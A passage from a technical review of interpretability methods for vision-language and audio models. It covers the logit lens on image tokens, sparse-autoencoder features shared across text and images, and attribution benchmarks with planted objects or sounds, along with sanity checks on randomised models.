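where P is the perplexity of the correct answer, a measure of how unlikely the model considers it. P_base comes from the inpainted photo, P_source from the original, and P_patched from the inpainted photo with the copied output. If these are 10, 2 and 4, the head restores (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 75 percent of the difference.

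Nearly all heads scored close to zero. The important ones were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. Few of the top ten heads for naming were also in the top ten for boxes, but switching off the naming heads still made the boxes much worse. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the model identifies the object before it locates it.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) set every image token to zero at one layer of a related model, LLaVA-NeXT, and had GPT-4o mini rate the coherence of the resulting answers. Zeroing the tokens in the early layers ruined the answers, but zeroing them after layer 12 had a negligible effect.

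Coherence is a weak measure because a fluent description of the wrong picture is also coherent. But the result is consistent with the blocking experiments, in which most of the transfer also occurred in the first half of this model. Researchers who find a feature on image tokens in layer 24 should first check that the model still uses those tokens.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which researchers also use on audio tokens, passes a vector h from any layer through the language model's final output step:

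p = softmax(W_U h)

The matrix W_U gives each vocabulary entry a score, and the highest-scoring entry becomes the image token's label. Doing this for every image token gives a grid of words that can be laid over the photo.

Neo and colleagues found that in late layers, many image tokens decoded to words for what their patch showed, even though LLaVA's training doesn't require image tokens to predict anything. Some of the words were quite specific, such as "diam" (the start of "diamond") on a sweater with a diamond pattern.

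For each of 170 photos with large objects, Neo and colleagues chose the best layer and measured the share of the object's tokens that had its name as their top word. The average was only 23.7 percent, and for Qwen2-VL-2B it was 6.5 percent. Choosing the best layer separately for each photo somewhat inflates these figures.

However, the count treats any other word as a miss. "Diam" on a sweater would count as wrong, as would the names of parts and words in other languages, even though LLaVA's tokens sometimes decoded to Chinese or Korean.

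The output matrix also favours the *next* word. In a picture of written text, Krojer and colleagues' method, LatentLens, linked one image token to "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato", a likely continuation. LatentLens compares an image token with the internal vectors of words in about three million captions, so a match comes with a whole phrase, such as "large tower with clocks". GPT-5 judged an average of 68 percent of image tokens interpretable with LatentLens and 24 percent with the logit lens, across 15 models and all layers.

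The standard was fairly lenient, since a token passed if any one of five descriptions fit, even one of something elsewhere in the image. The same standard applied to both methods, so the comparison is fair, but 68 percent is not the share of tokens that describe their own patch. Krojer and colleagues also note that they did not study whether these descriptions affect the model's answers.

A word on the grid doesn't necessarily affect the model's output. In one photo of apples, Neo and colleagues found numbers on background tokens that seemed to count the apples. Replacing these tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers reappeared at the same positions. They can't have come from the original tokens, so the language model must have produced them in later layers, perhaps by drawing on other image tokens.

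The logit lens can also be adapted to the vision encoder. In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li and colleagues skipped all the encoder's layers after a chosen one, passed that layer's output through the connector and into the language model, and read the words at a late layer of the language model. In 50 photos, words for attributes such as "fur" and "yellow" became more common from encoder layer 5 and peaked around layer 15. Names of whole objects, such as "bear", then replaced them.

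This might mean that the encoder recognises textures and colours before objects. However, the connector learned to translate only the encoder's final output, so earlier layers may contain information that it can't translate. Li and colleagues argue that it can translate earlier layers' outputs because each layer adds to the previous vector, but they acknowledge that training a separate connector for each layer would be more rigorous.

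### Training tokens to name their own patches

Low hit rates can be a fault of the lens or of the tokens. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, tried to change the tokens. They used photos in which people had drawn boxes around objects and added a loss to the usual training on text:

L = (average of −log p(v) over tokens inside the box) + (average of −log(1 − p(v)) over tokens outside it)

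Here v is a word such as "cat", and p(v) is the probability that the logit lens gives it at an image token in the last layer. The first term is about 0.7 if the average token inside the box gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, and about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9.

The researchers turned the resulting maps into outlines by applying a threshold. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RefCOCOg, a dataset of objects described in sentences, the overlap with the true outlines was 53.2 percent before training, 54.5 percent after training on text alone, and 65.9 percent after training with the extra loss.

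Training that rewards overlap almost always improves it, so other tests are more informative. In a pointing task with new kinds of objects, LLaVA-1.5's median error fell from 12.95 pixels with text training to 9.21 with the extra loss. On questions about whether an object is present, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 90.5 to 93.9 percent. The boxes improved performance on these tasks as well as the maps, though some of the gain may come from the additional labels, which the comparison model didn't have.

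These maps explain the retrained model and can't show what the original one represented. They also come from the last layer, after which no text token can draw on the image tokens. A patch's brightness there therefore can't have caused the answer, though it may reflect information the model used in earlier layers.

### Information that is present but unused

Veikherman and colleagues used the logit lens to study whether a model gives the wrong colour for a traffic light because its image tokens lack the right colour or because the model fails to use that information.

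For each token inside the object's box, the logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary. The token's score is the share of competing words that rank below the correct one. If the correct word is "red" and it ranks 40th, while "green" ranks 12th, "blue" 300th and "yellow" 500th, the score is 2/3. A simple classifier then combines the scores from all layers and predicts whether the evidence is present. With this score, the correct word no longer has to come first, the requirement that made the earlier hit rates so low. A second classifier checks whether the model represents the object itself.

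On questions about colour, material and shape, both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4 percent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

The classifiers make mistakes, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present. If the classifiers miss the evidence in a share m of errors, and in a share n after the researchers add noise to the object, the bound is

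μ ≥ 1 − m/n

This follows if the classifiers detect no evidence in at least a fraction n of the cases where it is truly absent. Those cases make up 1 − μ of the errors, so m must be at least (1 − μ)n. The bounds were 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen.

The assumption could fail if the classifiers rely on objects' typical colours. "Yellow" might rank highly for a token that represents "banana" even if the token contains nothing about the colour of this particular banana. Objects with unusual colours would be a good additional test.

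The researchers also increased the attention from every text token to the object's box. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors where the classifiers had found the evidence and 12 percent of the others, a difference that supports the diagnosis. But about three-quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so the model often answered wrongly even when the right tokens held the information and received more attention. Similarly, a feature for "red" could be active on exactly the right patches while the model answers "green".

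### Features that respond to both text and images

Some features seem to represent the same thing in words and pictures. Goh's 2021 paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, is an early account of them in CLIP. OpenAI's example is a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a photo of a spider, the comic book character, and an image of the written word "spider". All three inputs are images, so even the word occupies a region of pixels.

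In 2024, Anthropic described features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to both text tokens and images. One is active for the Golden Gate Bridge's name in English or Japanese and for a photo of the bridge. According to the full paper (Templeton, 2026 version), the SAEs had up to 34 million features and were trained only on text. Their training therefore doesn't explain the image responses, which is good evidence that the model uses some of the same directions for text and images.

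Later work on open models found less sharing of features between text and images, especially in early layers. Rajaram and colleagues trained SAEs on both text and image tokens at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT. Raters described each feature's text examples and image examples separately and judged whether the descriptions matched. The proportion of features with matching descriptions rose with depth. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the most active features for an image class with those for its name in LLaVA-1.5 and found some overlap for most of the classes examined.

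Rajaram and colleagues also added directions to every image token of a new photo. When the direction was the difference between the average image tokens of two classes, the model's answers changed as expected. For instance, the model described a photo of hay bales pushed towards "pizza" as an outdoor picnic. Directions taken from the words for the same classes worked no better than random ones.

This makes the shared features harder to interpret, because they are most common in deep layers, where this model seems to have largely stopped using its image tokens. A match between text and image examples at layer 24 may be real and still contribute little to how the model processes images.

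How many features images and text share also depends on the SAE's design. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes SAEs trained on vectors from CLIP and similar models, one per image or caption. Standard SAEs mostly learned separate features for images and text, even for matching pairs. An SAE that selects features one at a time, subtracting what each explains before selecting the next, learned more features that respond to both.

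*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) offers a way to explain the split. It models a matching image and caption as

x = Σ z_i φ_i and y = Σ z_i ψ_i

Concept i has the same activation z_i in images and text, but its direction is φ_i in images and ψ_i in text. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, a single feature halfway between them is 30 degrees from each and captures cos²(30°) = 75 percent of the squared length. An SAE could reconstruct both exactly by learning two features, for example one for pictures of zebras and one for the word "zebra". Finding separate features therefore doesn't show that the model treats the pictures and the word as unrelated.

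An SAE's features also depend on which tokens it is trained on. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) starts with an SAE from a text-only language model and continues training it on the vision–language version. The features stayed close to the originals when trained on text tokens but diverged in the early layers when trained on image tokens, because vectors from the connector are distributed differently from word vectors.

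### One feature with a word and a region

An SAE on a language model receives each vector without its position, so the same feature can be active on an image patch and on a word. In LLaVA-1.5, a feature's first 576 activations form a 24 × 24 map of the image, and the rest belong to text tokens. The activations on the image and those on the text can have different causes.

Suppose a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge comes with the question "Where was this taken?", and the bridge feature is active on the patches over the towers and on the word "this". The word alone has nothing to do with bridges, but it comes after the image, so attention has probably copied the information from the image tokens. If so, the towers caused the activation on "this", and tracing it back to the pixels should highlight the towers.

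If the question is "Is this the Golden Gate Bridge?", the feature will probably be active on the name even when the photo shows a cat, so the activation has a text position but no corresponding image region. A question that follows the image can't activate any feature on the image tokens, but a caption placed before the image could.

Researchers could distinguish these cases by running the same question with a different photo and the same photo with a different question. Separate thresholds for image and text tokens also make sense. Neo and colleagues note that image tokens typically have much larger norms, so a single threshold could highlight half the map and still miss the word. To find out which activation the answer depends on, researchers could remove the feature at one layer, first only from the image tokens and then only from the text tokens.

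## Tests where the correct region is known in advance

Suppose an attribution map for the answer "boat" highlights only the water. The map could be wrong, or the model could recognise boats by the water around them. Comparing the map with an outline of the boat can't show which is true. For this reason, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) treats agreement with human labels as a measure of how plausible a map is.

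Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) states its main finding in its title. The reason may be that the attribution methods work no better on larger models, or that the larger models use more of the background.

Researchers test attribution maps on inputs built so that only one region should contain the evidence. They also make maps for models with random weights, which have learned nothing, to see whether the maps still look convincing.

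### The pointing game

The pointing game counts a hit when an attribution map's highest-scoring pixel is inside the labelled object, and the score is the share of images with a hit. If the object covers 30 percent of a photo, a random pixel has a 30 percent chance of a hit. Photographers tend to put the object at the centre, so a map that always peaks there would often do better and is a useful baseline.

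Ties can distort the score. If a method gives each 16 × 16-pixel patch a single value, 256 pixels share the maximum, and a widely used toolkit counts a hit if any of them is inside the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead picked one of the tied pixels at random. This removed most of the advantage of KernelSHAP and LIME, two methods that hide whole regions of the image. When the paper averaged every map over 16-pixel squares, AttnLRP and LRP with the γ-rule did best on a vision transformer.

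The shape of the label also affects the results. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional networks and transformers, using 1,000 photos. It replaces each outline with the smallest rectangle around the object, which makes hits easier. The rectangle around a diagonal baseball bat, for example, is mostly background.

A variant called the energy pointing game uses the whole map instead of its highest point. Its score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the object's box. In either version, a low score can mean that the map is wrong or that the model uses the background.

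### Grids of several images

A grid test joins several photos of different classes into one image, usually in two rows of two. Researchers make an attribution map for one of the classes and calculate

score = Σ A⁺(p) over the correct cell / Σ A⁺(p) over the whole grid

where A⁺(p) is the attribution at pixel p, with negative values set to zero. *How to Probe* (2025) uses the same definition. If the four cells have totals of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the score for the class in the first cell is 60 percent. A uniform map scores 25 percent.

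Each grid cell contains an object and its surroundings. If a model recognises boats by the water, a map that highlights the water is still highlighting the correct cell, so this doesn't lower its score.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, made 500 grids from ImageNet photos that were easy to classify and tested several kinds of vision transformer. Their own method, DAVE, averages maps over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image. These are some of the scores in percent, with the energy pointing game on ordinary photos in the last column:

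| Method | ViT, grid | DeiT-III, grid | DINO, grid | DINO, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 32.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 31.7 | 37.0 | 72.2 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 82.3 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 53.8 | 37.5 | 76.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 65.8 | 51.3 | 83.4 |

LeGrad adds up gradients with respect to the attention weights in each layer. On DINO, it puts 82 percent of its attribution inside the object's box, nearly the best result, but on the grid it scores 29 percent, hardly above chance. Its maps seem to find objects in general without showing which one led to the class in question. The grid is useful because an ordinary photo with one main object can't reveal this problem.

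A low grid score can mean that the map is wrong or that the model partly bases its score for "boat" on the other three photos. The same methods scored much higher on B-cos transformers, whose design makes their calculations easier to explain. Input × gradient reached 55.7 percent on one of them, and DAVE reached 88.4 percent on another. Some of the gap could arise because B-cos models take the evidence for each class from its own cell. Researchers could check by replacing the other three photos and measuring how much the score for "boat" changes. If it hardly changes, any attribution outside the boat's cell is probably an error in the map.

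Grids also differ from the images the model was trained on. They have sharp borders through the middle and four main subjects, and shrinking the photos can remove fine detail. A method that does well on grids may do worse on ordinary photos.

### Scenes drawn by a computer

Synthetic scenes avoid the borders and give more control. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes with questions about them, such as "What colour is the small cube?" The software that drew the scene records which pixels belong to the cube. A model that answers correctly on many scenes must be using those pixels. Arras and colleagues compared ten attribution methods, and some of their conclusions contradicted earlier comparisons.

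The correct region is less obvious for a question such as "What colour is the cube left of the sphere?" The model has to find the sphere as well, so a map that highlights both objects shouldn't lose points.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) presents 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Researchers can remove any part and run the model again. Suppose the score for the correct species falls by 6 without the beak and by 1 without the tail. A map that gives the tail more credit than the beak misrepresents this model, even if a person would consider the tail more important. But like leave-one-out scores, removing one part at a time misses the importance of parts that can replace each other.

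Both datasets were made when most of this work concerned convolutional networks. Their designs also work for transformers, but invented birds and coloured cubes are very different from the photos people give to large vision models.

### A sound at a known time

The audio equivalent is to insert a short sound into a recording at a chosen time. Suppose a one-second bark starts at 12.0 seconds in a 30-second clip. Whisper's encoder produces 50 frames per second, so the bark should occupy frames 600 to 649 of 1,500. A uniform map would place 50/1,500 = 3.3 percent of its weight there. A map with 40 percent of its weight on those frames scores 12 times higher than a uniform one on this measure, even though most of its weight is elsewhere.

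Each frame is initially computed from 65 milliseconds of sound, so the one or two frames on either side of the bark also include some of it, and leaving them out of the score is fairer. Moving the bark to 20.0 seconds should move the peak to frames 1,000 to 1,049. Inserting a second of some other sound at 12.0 seconds is a good control, because a model might respond to the abrupt cut rather than the bark.

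In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) ran several tests of this kind on models other than Whisper. Their method works much like KernelSHAP. It makes about 3,000 copies of the recording with random stretches silenced or replaced with noise, and uses the classifier's scores on them to estimate an importance value for each 100-millisecond segment. They scored these values by AUC, the chance that a random segment inside the target sound has a higher value than a random segment outside it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

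In the most informative test, researchers added coughs to recordings of emotional speech, but only where the speaker was labelled happy. The classifier's AUC for recognising happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which showed that it had learned to use the coughs. The importance values located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. For one recording, the researchers also computed importance values for a classifier trained without the added coughs. For that classifier, the word "great" was the most important segment and the cough had only a little importance. The recording and the method were the same for both classifiers, so the difference in importance values must come from what each classifier had learned.

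Even a planted sound can have a label that's too long. Bolaños and colleagues also joined ten drum hits end to end and trained a model to count the kicks. Most of a drum hit's energy is at the start, so the rest of the labelled interval may not matter to the model. When they kept only the first 0.25 seconds of each label, the best AUC rose to nearly 1. They also ran a faithfulness test, which masks the most important segments and measures the drop in the model's score. On the drum recordings, a version of KernelSHAP ranked first on this test but worst when judged against the known positions of the kicks. Insertion tests have a similar design, so a good insertion score doesn't guarantee that a map highlights a planted sound.

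*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) takes this approach further. It plants a misleading sound in the training data, keeps only the important parts of each recording, and has six audio–language models describe them. A language model then looks for concepts that recur across recordings. This could help researchers find a shortcut they didn't know to look for.

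*Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier* uses synthetic ten-second clips with one to three household sounds at random times. The classifier, a convolutional network, learned only which sounds each clip contained. For comparison, a second version of the network learned from labels that gave the times as well:

| Method | IoU | Pointing game |
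|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 82.6% |
| Network trained with times | 0.45 | 97.9% |
| Random values | 0.19 | 28.3% |
| Loudness | 0.16 | 15.9% |

Integrated gradients did far better than chance, but the small gap in IoU between the first two rows is misleading. The paper's best threshold for integrated gradients marks the top 44 percent of each clip, or 4.4 seconds, so a one-second sound can have an IoU of at most 1/4.4 = 0.23, even if the map is perfect. At other thresholds, the network trained with times reached 0.65, while integrated gradients never exceeded 0.39. The pointing game, which needs no threshold, shows the difference more clearly.

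### Splicing video

Researchers could test video models by splicing a short action into a longer clip, but published examples seem to be rare. *READ* (2026) evaluates attribution for VideoMamba, a non-transformer video model, using boxes around objects in 300 clips and labelled steps in videos of everyday tasks. These labels mark content that was already in the videos, so an attribution that misses them is as ambiguous as it would be in a photo.

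In a spliced test on VideoMAE, the inserted frames should begin and end at the edges of the model's two-frame blocks. With sixteen sampled frames, counted from 0, replacing frames 6 to 9 changes exactly two of the eight blocks, and a uniform map would place 25 percent of its weight there. Starting at frame 7 would mix the two clips within a token. Because a cut is itself a sudden change, it makes sense to splice in an unrelated clip as a control.

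### Maps of a model that has learned nothing

A good attribution map should depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. If a map looks the same afterwards, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps didn't change noticeably even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Plain gradients passed the test, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradients of the last convolution layer.

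After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The outline remained because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which copies some of the picture into the map. A recognisable bird in such a map is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised a bird.

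Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients still produced maps that highlighted plausible parts of the image.

### The debate over randomising weights

Later work questioned how much a failed test shows about a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each image contains two objects and only one determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed: it highlighted the relevant object in the trained model and gave a visibly different map for a random one. In a photo of a single bird, by contrast, most of the edges and most of the evidence for the label are on the bird, so a method that finds either will highlight the same pixels.

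Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The test rewards maps that change, which gives noisy methods an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the model. The paper proves that random, uncorrelated maps get close to the best possible score when the test uses a standard measure of image similarity.

Starting the randomisation at the output also leaves the early layers intact for much of the test. When Binder and colleagues randomised the layers of a network above layer 12, LRP maps still highlighted faces and a fish's outline but not a lake or some grass. The untouched layers already responded very little to plain areas, so an accurate map should still not highlight them. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly in the randomisation test but beat the gradient methods when the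 researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the result. Suppose four patches have scores of 10, 11, 12 and 13 before randomisation and 13, 12, 11 and 10 afterwards. The cosine similarity is 0.98, even though the order of the patches has reversed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a real case from a vision transformer for medical images. After randomisation, the model's built-in explanation map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original. But the patch rankings were negatively correlated, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 10.9 percent, about the overlap expected by chance.

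*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing the randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. That is reasonable when every layer is randomised and the comparison uses signed scores and patch rankings. When only some layers are randomised, a map may stay similar because the other layers still perform much of the computation.

### SAEs on random transformers

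The same control works for SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in example texts were the ones where the feature was active.

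For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction measures were also similar in many cases. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models. In a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

In the trained models, however, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. This may explain why descriptions of the random models' features scored well. Random layers can still preserve the identity of the input word, so an SAE can find a feature for "Monday" and a description of it will be accurate, even though the model has learned nothing about days of the week.

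Something similar could easily happen with images. A vision transformer with random weights also carries information about each patch forward, because every layer adds its output to the previous vector. An SAE trained on it might find a feature for bright blue patches, with an activation map that covers the sky. A high overlap with labelled sky would then reflect pixel colour rather than anything the model had learned. Heap and colleagues studied only text, so this remains a prediction. Researchers could test it by training one SAE on a vision model and another on a randomised copy, then comparing their overlap scores.

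Another control keeps the trained model but replaces the trained SAE. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs on CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The monosemanticity score barely changed, but the score on their own test, which checks whether features respond to edited images, fell almost to zero.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models while keeping some of the SAEs' weights at or near their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that training found the right directions.

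Korznikov and colleagues also planted the correct features themselves. They made artificial vectors with 100 entries, each the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200, some common and most rare. All four kinds of SAE reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the planted features, mainly the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43 percent. An activation map can show exactly where an SAE feature is active even if the model doesn't use that feature's direction.

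### Applying planted answers to features

Most of the tests with grids and inserted sounds score explanations of a model's output. Studies of features have also used inputs built to have a known answer, but mainly to test what a feature represents or whether it responds. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) uses collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checks whether an SAE learns a separate feature for each object, which standard SAEs had difficulty doing. The SAE received one pooled vector for the whole collage, so its features had no activation maps to score.

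Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich used moving-ball videos to test whether features respond to motion, and Klotz and colleagues used edited photos to test whether features respond to a changed attribute. Han and colleagues tested the location of causes, but they used insertion tests, in which the correct region isn't known beforehand. There seems to be no published test that plants an object or a sound and then scores the maps of individual SAE features against its position.

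A grid test of this kind would not be hard to run. For a "dog" feature, researchers could place a dog photo in one cell of a 2 × 2 grid and fill the others with photos that don't activate the feature on their own. If the image is 224 × 224 pixels and the patches are 16 pixels wide, each cell covers exactly 7 × 7 patches, so no patch contains parts of two photos. Researchers could then score the activation map and the attribution map separately. If the feature activates most strongly on a high-norm token in another cell, the activation map will miss the dog, but a good attribution map should still highlight it. Repeating the test with the dog photo in each of the four cells would show whether the result depends on position.

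Some features would be harder to test. Han and colleagues' "Despair" feature requires both pills and a frowning face, so a collage that separates them might not activate it. Features for "indoor scene" or a speaker's accent don't have a single correct region. Inpainting an object out of a real photo, as in the experiments on vision–language models, produces a more natural image than a collage, but it works only for causes that researchers can outline and remove.
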